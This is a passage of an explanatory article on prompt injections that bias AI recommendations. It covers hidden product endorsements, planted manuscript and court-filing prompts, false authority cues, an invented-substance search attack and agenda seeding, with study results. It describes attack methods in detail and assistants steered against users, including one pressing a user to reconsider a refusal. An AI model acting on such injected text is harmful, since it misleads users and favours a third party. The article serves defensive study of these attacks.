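# Detecting prompt injections that bias recommendations rather than trigger actions

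## What prompt injection is and the two kinds of effect it can have

Prompt injection is text that an AI assistant treats as an instruction even though it comes from a source with no authority over the assistant. An attacker can put such text in a web page, an email or a shared file and wait for an assistant to read it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples of the possible effects. In one, a user asks for help with the night's email, and a message from a stranger leads the assistant to find the user's bank statements and send them off. In the other, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and text planted in a listing leads the assistant to recommend that listing regardless of the user's stated preferences. Sending the bank statements leaves a record, but the apartment recommendation looks like any other advice.

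### What the model receives

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Repeating that step produces an answer. An assistant consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, and the software decides what goes into the sequence. For a single question the model may receive:

- the developer's standing instructions, or system prompt;
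- the user's request and the conversation so far;
- retrieved documents, which are pages or files that a search fetches and the software places in the input before the model answers;
- tool results, such as the contents of a calendar that the assistant has just opened;
- entries from persistent memory, the facts and preferences that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations.

The model receives all its input as one stream of text, with markers between the parts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this stream grows as an assistant works. The model writes a request to a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the stream, and the model continues from there. An assistant that reads twenty web pages therefore has text written by twenty strangers in the same input as its instructions.

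These parts do not have equal authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions and assigns each instruction an authority level. Text on a web page has no such authority. Researchers disagree somewhat about the cases in between. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trust only the system prompt and what the user types, and treat retrieved documents and stored memories as untrusted. Wang and colleagues classify documents from a retrieval database as partly trusted, and note that most researchers trust them.

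### Why the boundary between data and instructions is unreliable

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before the visitor's text arrives, so that the database never runs that text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no equivalent defense may ever exist for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model processes everything it receives in the same way, by predicting the next token.

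Developers try to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of the input as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine which role the model internally assigns to the text. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took a short conversation about gardening, removed its tags and wrapped it all in user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning were still classified by their style rather than their tag, with an average probability of 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text.

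The same measurement predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. But all of those attempts were meant to trigger an action, so the results don't show whether the same confusion explains how a planted product endorsement influences a recommendation.

Models have some resistance to prompt injection even though this boundary is unreliable. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack, thinks the laboratories' training has made injections much harder to pull off. Willison (2026) discusses an email-reading assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail.

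Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction. Better training of the model would not remove this further difficulty. Suppose a document tells its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should treat that sentence as content to report, but if the user asked it to carry out what the document requests, the sentence is a command the user has authorized. A list of suspicious phrases cannot distinguish these cases, so the definition of prompt injection depends on authority rather than wording.

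Direct prompt injection appears in the user's own turn, typically because the user wants to override the developer's rules. Indirect prompt injection appears in content that the assistant reads while working. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The attacker never accesses the recruiter's system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that a third party carries out the indirect attack and that the victim is often the user. Recommendation bias like that in the apartment example is almost always indirect, because a user has little reason to deceive the assistant about what to buy.

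### One page, two payloads

Suppose a user asks an assistant which cordless vacuum cleaner to buy for a flat with a dog. The assistant can search the web, open the user's files and send email. Its search finds a review comparing six machines, and somebody has planted a comment under it.

In the first version, the comment contains an action payload, which is injected text meant to make the assistant perform an act. It instructs the assistant to find the user's latest tax return and email it to an outside address. The software copies the whole page, including the comment, into the model's input. If the model follows the comment, its next output is a request to search the user's files. The tax return is then added to the input, and the model makes a second request to email it. The model may still go on to give good advice about vacuum cleaners.

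Attacks like this work on real products. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that was disguised as part of a compliance procedure and instructed ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about new employees.

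In the second version, the comment contains an influence payload, which is injected text meant to change what the assistant recommends, ranks, mentions or leaves out. The payload is an instruction to favour Tessel, an invented brand that the reviewer placed fifth. Tessel is the target, meaning the brand, product, source or claim that the attacker wants to promote or suppress. This time the assistant has no extra tool to call, and it writes an answer that puts Tessel first and supports the choice with a few plausible remarks about pet hair and battery life.

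| | Action payload | Influence payload |
|---|---|---|
| What an observer can see | A file search and an email that the request did not call for | An ordinary answer, after the same tool calls as on a clean page |
| When the effect appears | When the email leaves | When the user reads the answer, with the cost coming at purchase |
| Who bears the harm | The user, whose tax return a stranger now holds | The user, who buys a worse machine, and the makers of the better ones |
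| Whether the user could notice | Yes, from the sent folder or an activity log, though perhaps too late | Hardly, from one answer |

The last row matters most for detection. A question about vacuum cleaners gives the assistant no reason to use a tax return, so a single log entry showing that it did is enough to raise the alarm. Recommending a brand is a normal response to the question, and Tessel could be an honest answer. Perhaps another page praised it, or the model gave more weight to battery life than the reviewer did. To show that the comment changed the recommendation, an investigator would have to know what the assistant recommends without it, but the user sees only one answer. Reading the source page may not help either, because an attacker can hide the text in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display.

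Chang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify attacks. In their example, a user wants a summary of an unpaid invoice. One injection adds an action by making the assistant pay the invoice. Another keeps the sequence of actions the same and changes only the content, so the assistant reports a total of $50 instead of the actual $500. Their content category is broader than the influence payload because it also includes an injection that redirects a payment the user requested to the attacker's account. For detection, that case belongs with the stolen tax return, since the bank has a record of where the money went.

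A model that resists one kind of injection may still be vulnerable to the other. Chang and colleagues took 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of assistants that work with tools such as email and calendars, and paired each with one of the benchmark's own injections. None of the 40 injections succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna. They then rewrote the injections so that each kept to the subject of the user's request, altered only content and took effect under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 rewritten injections (17.5%) succeeded. The experiment does not isolate the effect of influence payloads, because the rewriting changed three properties at once and the altered content could be either a detail passed to a tool or a sentence in the answer. It does show that a model can resist a standard set of injections and still be vulnerable to rewritten versions of them.

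### Where the two kinds overlap

The division between action and influence is useful but imperfect, and a memory write is the clearest exception. Suppose the planted comment directs the assistant to store a note that the user prefers Tessel. Saving the note is an action that a log can record, but its effect is a bias that may appear weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the review page. In a case that Chang and colleagues describe, Microsoft's M365 Copilot summarised a document about Albert Einstein as requested, and the document led it to ask whether the summary had helped. The user's reply, whether positive or negative, then caused the assistant to store the attacker's instruction.

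Some classifications treat memory separately for this reason. Chang and colleagues record whether an injection is meant to change the assistant lastingly separately from whether it is meant to cause an action. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* reports that a Google DeepMind taxonomy has one class for attacks on an agent's reasoning and another for attacks on its long-term memory.

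A biased recommendation can also lead to an action. If the user tells the assistant to choose a vacuum cleaner and order it, the biased ranking leads to a purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase, which would probably stop an order for something the user never wanted. The pause is less likely to stop this order, because the user asked for a vacuum cleaner and the confirmation screen shows one. Software that checks each action against a fixed policy has the same problem, because the user authorised the purchase. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge more generally that control over actions does nothing against an injection whose payload is text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary.

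### How researchers count successes

Most published figures on prompt injection come from compliance tests. A compliance test records, yes or no, whether the model did what the injected text asked. For the tax return, the tester checks whether an email with the file went to the attacker's address. For Tessel, the tester might check whether the brand came first, although a machine that climbs from fifth place to second would then count as a no. The attack success rate is the share of runs that end in a yes:

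attack success rate = runs in which the model followed the injected instruction ÷ all runs

If the assistant sends the tax return in 24 runs out of 200, the rate is 12%. Guo and Wei (2026) calculate the same rate in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* by averaging scores across queries. Pattern checks and a small classifier score each query 1 if the model followed the injected instruction and 0 if it did not. On their collection of web-style pages, the average rate was 24.9% without defences and 4.7% with all their defences switched on.

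Attack success rates are comparable only if they define a run the same way. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual rate of 63.0% suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, which the single-attempt average doesn't show.

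## How hidden instructions steer a recommendation within one conversation

A stranger planted the comment about Tessel, but the company that makes Tessel, its provider, has more to gain from a recommendation. The provider already controls a page that assistants are likely to read, so it can add an instruction there without breaking into anything. This kind of payload is explicit because it contains an instruction about what to favour. Other influence payloads use only slanted or persuasive text.

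### How the comparison tilts

Suppose the assistant reads Tessel's product page alongside those of its rivals. The Tessel page contains ordinary specifications and a hidden instruction to recommend Tessel. The model weighs price, suction and battery life across all the pages, and if it also gives the instruction any weight, the comparison shifts in Tessel's favor. Tessel can do this without altering the rival pages or lying about its product.

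The bias can affect which product the assistant selects, how it orders the options, what reasons it gives, what it leaves out and what help it offers next. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of conversations in which several of these changed together. A simulated user needs an API gateway, software that receives requests from outside programs and passes them to the right service. Three invented products meet the user's requirements. The target, Rivo, requires 154.0 hours of engineering time. Its rivals require 134.4 and 140.0 hours and offer better monitoring or documentation.

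With neutral text in Rivo's record, the assistant recommended a rival called Talo and marked Rivo as not recommended. With the injected text, it recommended Rivo and gave new reasons. The user's notes mentioned that an earlier gateway had forced changes to client programs, and the assistant pointed out that Rivo would not. It offered to draft a Rivo configuration for the user to review, and the simulated user accepted Rivo. The reasons were relevant and consistent with Rivo's record, so checking them for errors would not have exposed the bias.

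A hidden instruction can change the order of the recommendations or what the assistant leaves out, even when the first choice stays the same. The assistant might move Tessel up the list without putting it first, or drop a sentence about its short battery life.

### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often such instructions occur on public pages. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches, some of them harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They accepted matches in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, then grouped the rest and reviewed them by hand,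 keeping only text that functioned as an instruction to a model.

In Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, yielded another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for injections.

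Even the Common Crawl count is a lower bound, because the phrase list misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site could show its payload only to AI visitors. The method also affects which kinds of injection are found. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's current task, but many of the search phrases were commands to disregard earlier instructions, so the search could easily have missed a provider who merely asked assistants to prefer its product.

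Most of the confirmed injections were not influence payloads. 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce random or endless text; 4,093 to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material; and 3,096 to expose AI visitors. The category closest to influence payloads, which Khodayari and colleagues call reputation manipulation, contained 1,521 injections, about 10% of the total. The table breaks down this category; its rows overlap because one injection can have several aims.

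| Aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Force a citation of the page | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Force a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Insert links to a site | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |

The host counts matter more than the injection counts here. Nearly all the forced citations came from one site that repeated a template on 540 pages, so they reflect one operator's decision. The job-candidate injections were few but spread over 23 hosts, which looks more like separate people trying the trick.

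Injections that require a particular word or answer in an AI reader's response were more common than promotional ones, with 2,499 instances. They typically help a forum or an application form recognise automated visitors. Two of the ten most widespread templates just require a fixed string. These injections seldom favour a brand, but they put words chosen by the page's author in the assistant's answer.

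Across all aims, site operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, contributors such as employers posting job advertisements wrote 17.6%, and people leaving comments wrote 1.8%. The practice may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

To measure how often the injections work, the researchers sampled 100 distinct ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model saw every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. A person checked each answer and found that the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

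Models followed injections most often when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The rate was 3.9% overall and 8.0% for small models. The overall rate fell to 1.1% with the page's full HTML and 0.2% with the raw server response, partly because these longer formats exceeded some models' input limits and caused errors in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs respectively. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

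These rates are weak evidence about recommendations. The sample mixed attacks with different aims, and the task didn't involve choosing between rivals. The check tested whether the model complied with the injected instruction, so a summary that described a product a little more warmly than the page justified would have counted as a failed attack.

### When the recommendation is a verdict

A scientist who asks an assistant to assess a submitted manuscript also receives a recommendation, to accept or reject it. The manuscript's authors are in the provider's position, since they control the text and benefit from a favourable answer. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for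 both. The other three dictated which strengths to praise and limited the weaknesses to small, easily fixed matters such as formatting. A review that followed those instructions would still contain criticism, so an editor could mistake it for a balanced one.

Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they send for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a trap could use any odd but neutral instruction, whereas the hidden instructions consistently served the authors' interests. In Lin's testing, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review.

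In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction to be positive. A doctored font made the instruction look like a copyright notice to human readers. Of the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Gemini-3-Flash raised its score for 76% and gave 71% a score of 8 or above when the instruction was present. For GPT-5.4, a newer model, the figures were 9.5% and 1.8%.

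The text of a review can change even when the score does not. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only about 9% to 13% of its low-scoring papers, depending on the conference, but 39% of its reviews contained fewer negative remarks after the injection. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since any change to the input can alter a review's wording. Li and colleagues count the reviews that became less negative without comparing them with those that became more negative.

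Hidden text has also affected real peer reviews. For ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers hid prompts in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that they identified hundreds. The organisers' own account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), states that they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. The prompts were meant to reveal AI use, not raise a score, so the episode shows that hidden text reaches reviewers' assistants and affects their output, but not that it changes verdicts. ICML's rules (2026) forbid prompt injection by authors but do not penalise prompts that only detect AI use.

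Litigants have tried similar payloads on courts. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut order of 6 August 2026 against a man who was representing himself. He had put tiny white text in a filing, telling any AI system that read it to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. He called this an audit of the court's AI. *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) reports that he kept hiding messages in new filings up to the morning of the hearing. The text influenced no ruling because the judge did not use AI to review filings. The judge still punished the attempt by withdrawing the man's permission to file electronically.

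A Brazilian labour court had ruled on a similar case on 13 May 2026, according to Migalhas, a legal news site. OAB-MT, a regional bar association, describes the hidden text as a white-on-white command in the opening petition. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's own AI flagged the text and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000. Neither case is evidence that a hidden instruction has changed a judgment.

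Eight days before the Brazilian ruling, an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais state courts published CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which warned judges about the danger. One example is an instruction to leave the opposing party's arguments out of a case summary. The centre advises judges to use AI only for limited tasks such as summarising, and to read all AI output critically. This advice works better against false statements than omissions, because a judge would have to go back to the filings to find an argument missing from the summary.

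### From the assistant's answer to the user's decision

A user can still decline Tessel after an assistant recommends it. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on biased recommendations mostly ended with the assistant's output, which leaves open whether the bias affects the user's choice. They therefore continued each simulated conversation until the user had a chance to authorise a product. They counted authorisation only when the user explicitly chose the target, not when the user showed interest in it or accepted an offer of further help.

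Their subject is proactive agents, which are assistants that offer suggestions without waiting to be asked. Such an agent can read the user's notes and history, but the provider cannot. The provider in the experiment controls only the text attached to its own product. It cannot change the product facts, the user's data, the agent's tools or its trusted instructions. The injected text steers three things that the agent would do anyway:

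- Target Control steers what the agent recommends, by keeping the target at the centre of the comparison.
- Private Binding steers the reasons, by having the agent connect what it knows about the user to true properties of the target.
- Prospective Support steers the follow-up, by having the agent offer future help that is specific to the target, such as a setup checklist.

Private Binding doesn't require the provider to know anything about the user. The same generic text works for every user because the agent fills in the personal reasons itself. The provider never receives the private information, so a monitor that looks for leaked data would find nothing.

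Wang and colleagues tested the payload on 24 kinds of task, including consumer purchases, travel and software. Each kind had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 task blocks per condition. Every block offered three products, and the target product always met the user's core requirements. It was the strongest option at the easiest level, involved trade-offs at the middle level, and was worse on quality and cost at the hardest. Within each block, only the provider's text differed between conditions. It was neutral in one condition and contained all three kinds of steering in another.

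GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, played the assistant. Six models took turns as the user: GPT-5 itself, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese models (GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The experiments used three existing test environments. In PARE, the assistant works alongside the user in simulated apps and can look up the user's notes. TGL first determines whether the assistant should speak, so some episodes contain no recommendation. ProPerSim automatically retrieves memories about the user before the assistant answers.

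The full payload raised authorisation of the target in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The averages over the six user models were:

| Environment | Target recommended, neutral → full | Target authorised, neutral → full | Gain in authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

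The researchers also tested parts of the payload separately, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user. The results show why an evaluation should also measure the user's decision. In PARE, Target Control alone led the assistant to recommend the target in 81.3% of episodes, and the user authorised it in 43.8%. Adding Prospective Support raised recommendations to 97.9% but lowered authorisations to 34.0%, so an evaluation that measured only recommendations would have ranked this second payload as stronger. With Private Binding in place of Prospective Support, recommendations were slightly lower, at 93.1%, but authorisations were much higher, at 79.9%.

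Longer proposals do not explain the strength of Private Binding. Wang and colleagues showed the simulated user 43 pairs of proposals from PARE again, in different versions. The user accepted 55.8% of the proposals written under Target Control alone and 60.5% after the researchers roughly doubled their length. It accepted 90.7% of the shorter proposals that correctly matched the product to the user. It rejected every proposal whose configuration did not fit the user's requirements, regardless of length.

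In PARE, most of the target's gain came from episodes in which the user would otherwise have chosen nothing. With GPT-5 in both roles and neutral text, the user chose the target in 11.8% of episodes, a rival in 24.3% and nothing in 63.9%. Under the full payload, those figures were 88.2%, 1.4% and 10.4%. This was probably in part because the payload made the assistant write a complete, personal proposal that ended with a request for a decision. With neutral text, the PARE assistant almost never used the user's private context to support the target. The gain was smallest in ProPerSim, whose assistant already personalised its advice. To separate the effect of bias from that of a more persuasive proposal, a comparison could have the assistant argue equally thoroughly for whichever product it judged best without the payload.

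Product quality still limited the effect. In every setting that the researchers broke down by difficulty, the full payload produced some authorisations for the weaker targets, but fewer than for the stronger ones. Adding Prospective Support to the other two kinds of steering helped the weakest targets most, raising their authorisation by 17.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the strongest.

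A second experiment let the conversation run for up to five exchanges. In each of its 25 tasks, the provider sought a commitment, such as unpaid work or attendance at an event, that the user had good reasons to refuse. With GPT-5 in both roles, the assistant materially supported the provider's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32%. Full authorisation rose from 8% to 24%, a difference of only four tasks.

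In one of these tasks, run with Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant, a software company wanted to publish a user's private thank-you message as a testimonial. The user refused both with and without the injection. The assistant drafted the refusal when there was no injection. With the injection, it recommended giving permission, and after the user first refused, it argued that a personal attribution would not commit the user's employer and asked the user to reconsider. Measuring only the user's decision would miss this kind of biased advice.

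All the users in these experiments were language models, and the results varied by model. In TGL with neutral text, Claude Opus 4.6 authorised the target in 1.4% of episodes and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4%, on the same tasks with the same assistant. The tasks were also synthetic. In the main experiment, the user saw at most one proposal for an invented product and then made one decision, with no chance to read an independent review or take more time to decide. Wang and colleagues ran each block only once per condition and did not test any defences. They present the authorisation rates as results within their benchmark, not as estimates of how real people would behave.

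## Steering without an instruction, and where persuasion becomes manipulation

Tessel's maker could delete the hidden instruction and still bias the comparison. The product page could claim that a famous vet recommends Tessel, or that 50,000 households bought one last month. Neither claim is an instruction, but an assistant has to draw conclusions from what it reads to compare products, so accepting either claim as evidence can change its recommendation, just as obeying an instruction can.

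### False cues on a slightly worse option

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, BiasRecBench, to measure how far claims like these move a choice. A model sees a handful of options, typically five, and picks the best one. The researchers then attach a false cue to one of the worse options and ask again. There are 200 cases in each of three tasks:

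- In paper review, the best option is an accepted paper that reviewers scored above 7, and the others are borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6.
- In shopping, the best product meets every requirement in the user's query, and the others miss one secondary requirement.
- In recruitment, the best candidate meets all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others meet exactly two.

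The options are deliberately close in quality. Suppose a claim about sales is worth a little to the model. If Tessel is far behind its rivals, the claim narrows the gap without changing the winner, and a test that records only the winner shows no bias. If the products are equally good, the choice is partly random and no answer is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore require a gap that is small but greater than zero:

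0 < S(best option) − S(other option) ≤ ε

S is the option's quality score, such as the number of criteria it meets, and ε is the largest gap allowed. In recruitment, ε is 1. To check that the gap matters, the researchers ran the recruitment task on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with weaker candidates who met either one or two fewer criteria than the best candidate. The table shows how often the model chose the best candidate before and after the addition.

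| Added to a weaker candidate | One criterion behind | Two criteria behind |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by an authority | 85.0% → 73.5% | 98.5% → 99.0% |
| Prestigious background | 85.0% → 78.0% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| Urgency | 85.0% → 84.0% | 98.5% → 98.0% |
| Explicit command to choose the candidate | 85.0% → 61.5% | 99.0% → 99.0% |

With the wider gap, GPT-4o looks immune even to a command. This pattern also limits the harm to any one user, who ends up with the second-best option rather than a terrible one. Sellers have more at stake, because many compete against products of similar quality.

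The main experiment used the narrow gap and four models. Each cell again shows how often the model chose the best option before and after the cue.

| Task and false cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: prestigious affiliation | 92.5 → 60.0 | 95.0 → 57.0 | 94.0 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 68.0 |
| Papers: popularity | 92.5 → 67.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |
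| Shopping: famous brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Shopping: high sales | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Shopping: flash sale or low stock | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |
| Recruitment: executive's endorsement | 64.5 → 44.0 | 83.5 → 41.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 | 80.0 → 74.5 |
| Recruitment: prestigious background | 64.5 → 54.0 | 87.0 → 87.5 | 82.0 → 72.0 | 80.0 → 86.5 |
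| Recruitment: competing job offer | 64.5 → 71.0 | 76.5 → 83.5 | 82.0 → 86.0 | 80.0 → 88.0 |

Authority and popularity cues lowered accuracy for every model. Urgency cues were much less effective. A flash sale substantially affected only GPT-4o, and all four models chose more accurately when a weaker candidate claimed to have another offer. Boasting also had little effect; rewriting a paper to claim an unprecedented breakthrough changed accuracy by no more than four points.

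Small differences in the table deserve little weight. In recruitment, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any cue was added ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the cues tested, although the clean task should have been the same each time. Its accuracy fell 42 points after an executive's endorsement, which is more than that 34.5-point range, but its smaller changes could be noise.

Models that resisted commands could still be swayed by cues such as the sales claim. When a shopping option carried a command to buy it, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 97.0%, but the sales claim lowered its accuracy by 28.5 points. Tang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, with a version of similar size trained to reason before answering. The command cut Qwen2.5-14B's shopping accuracy from 89.5% to 8.5% and the reasoning model's from 91.0% to 45.0%. With the sales claim, both models had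 an accuracy of 66.5%.

A model can reasonably change its choice in response to a cue, because sales and affiliations are weak evidence of quality, and weak evidence can settle a near-tie. The benchmark's assumption that a cue leaves the option's quality unchanged is correct because the cue is fabricated, but the model cannot know that. An invented degree from a famous university bears directly on one of the recruitment criteria. The results therefore combine two weaknesses, believing a false claim and giving a claim too much weight. Repeating the test with cues that the model could verify would help separate them.

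A warning in the system prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss caused by the sales claim from 19.5 to 8.5 points, and the loss caused by a prestigious affiliation in paper review from 10.0 to 3.5.

### A true statement about an invented substance

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the product listing contains only true statements. Invented sales figures, by contrast, would break the rules of any marketplace that requires accurate listings. In the attack, the seller adds a line saying that the product does not contain a certain substance. The substance does not exist, so the model has no information about it, and an assistant with a search tool may look it up. The search returns pages the seller has planted, which describe the substance as harmful and warn that products without such a statement may contain it. The assistant then ranks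 the seller's product above its rivals.

The attacker has to invent the substance because a model already has beliefs about real ones, and honest pages about them would compete with the planted ones in a search. The attack includes no command for a detector to find. Davidson and colleagues call it "on-policy" because each step relies on behavior that developers want: looking up unfamiliar terms, protecting users from harm and giving a clear recommendation.

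The researchers tested it on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, using real listings for beauty products, food supplements, jobs and holiday rentals. For jobs and rentals, the invented item was a contract clause or procedure instead of a substance. In each trial, a model ranked seven listings, one of which carried the statement, and the researchers recorded whether that listing reached the top two. Five invented terms, five planted texts and ten samples of listings gave 250 trials for each model, dataset and condition.

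Across conditions, the planted text was absent, appeared in the user's message before or after the listings, or arrived as a search result after the listings. The search tool was simulated, so the experiment shows what models do with such a result but not how often a real search engine would return it.

The statement alone had little effect. A search that returned nothing also left most models near their usual ranking, so the planted text was responsible for the shift. Placed in the user's message before the listings, it moved almost every model on every dataset. As a search result, it divided the models:

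- Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved on most datasets.
- GPT 5.4, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tended to rank the listing about where they did without the attack, or lower.

This split is not visible in averages over all models. When the listing was in the middle of the list, it reached the top two in 56% of trials for beauty products, 50% for jobs, 46% for rentals and 35% for supplements. With the statement alone, it did so in 39%, 40%, 41% and 23% of trials, respectively. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the resistant models benefited from training that gives tool results less authority than a user's words.

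The search tool exposes models to the planted text. In a separate test of whether models would look up the invented term, the larger model in each family searched more often than the smaller one. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the planted text influenced most, were also among those that searched most often. These search rates could be too high, because models were prompted to take whatever steps they needed to be confident, or too low, because each model could search only once.

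Some of the resistance came from inattention. OpenAI's models did not mention the statement in 94% to 100% of their answers about jobs and rentals, and when they did discuss such a statement, they often treated it as clumsy writing. In rentals, five of the eight models misread the statement in 18% to 36% of answers, because the invented clauses sounded like tenant protections and their absence looked like a drawback.

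Models could also recognize the fabrication and still act on it. When the researchers asked directly, seven of the eight models identified the planted text as fake in at least 98% of trials. When the text arrived as a search result during ranking, no model called it manipulation in more than 10% of its answers on any dataset. Claude Opus 4.8 was more suspicious when the text followed the listings in the user's message, calling it manipulation in 10% to 32% of answers, depending on the dataset. When the text came as a search result, the same model sometimes checked the claim against the beauty products' ingredient lists. In one answer it correctly noted that none of the seven products contained the substance, but still counted the explicit statement as a meaningful reassurance.

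Telling models to distrust unfamiliar terms would not solve the problem, because genuine new terms are unfamiliar too, and an assistant that ignored everything it didn't recognize would miss real safety warnings. Davidson and colleagues collected real ingredients and laws that first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Given one of these and one invented term, the models rated the real one as more credible only 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

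### Changing what a research agent investigates

A research agent searches in several rounds and writes a report, and what it reads in one round affects what it looks for in the next. Luo, Chen and colleagues exploited this in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) with a method they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a measure of product quality and publishes pages on which the target scores best. For Tessel, the measure might be how well a vacuum cleaner's suction holds up over a year.

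The researchers built a closed collection of web pages covering 20 kinds of consumer product. Each kind had five invented products scored on four ordinary criteria. The correct answer was the product that led on three of them, and the target, which the attacker wanted recommended, came third overall. The attacker could add three pages. In the attack called agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion and never named the target, but claimed that most reviews overlook a new measure. The other two pages explained that measure and reported that the target was far ahead on it.

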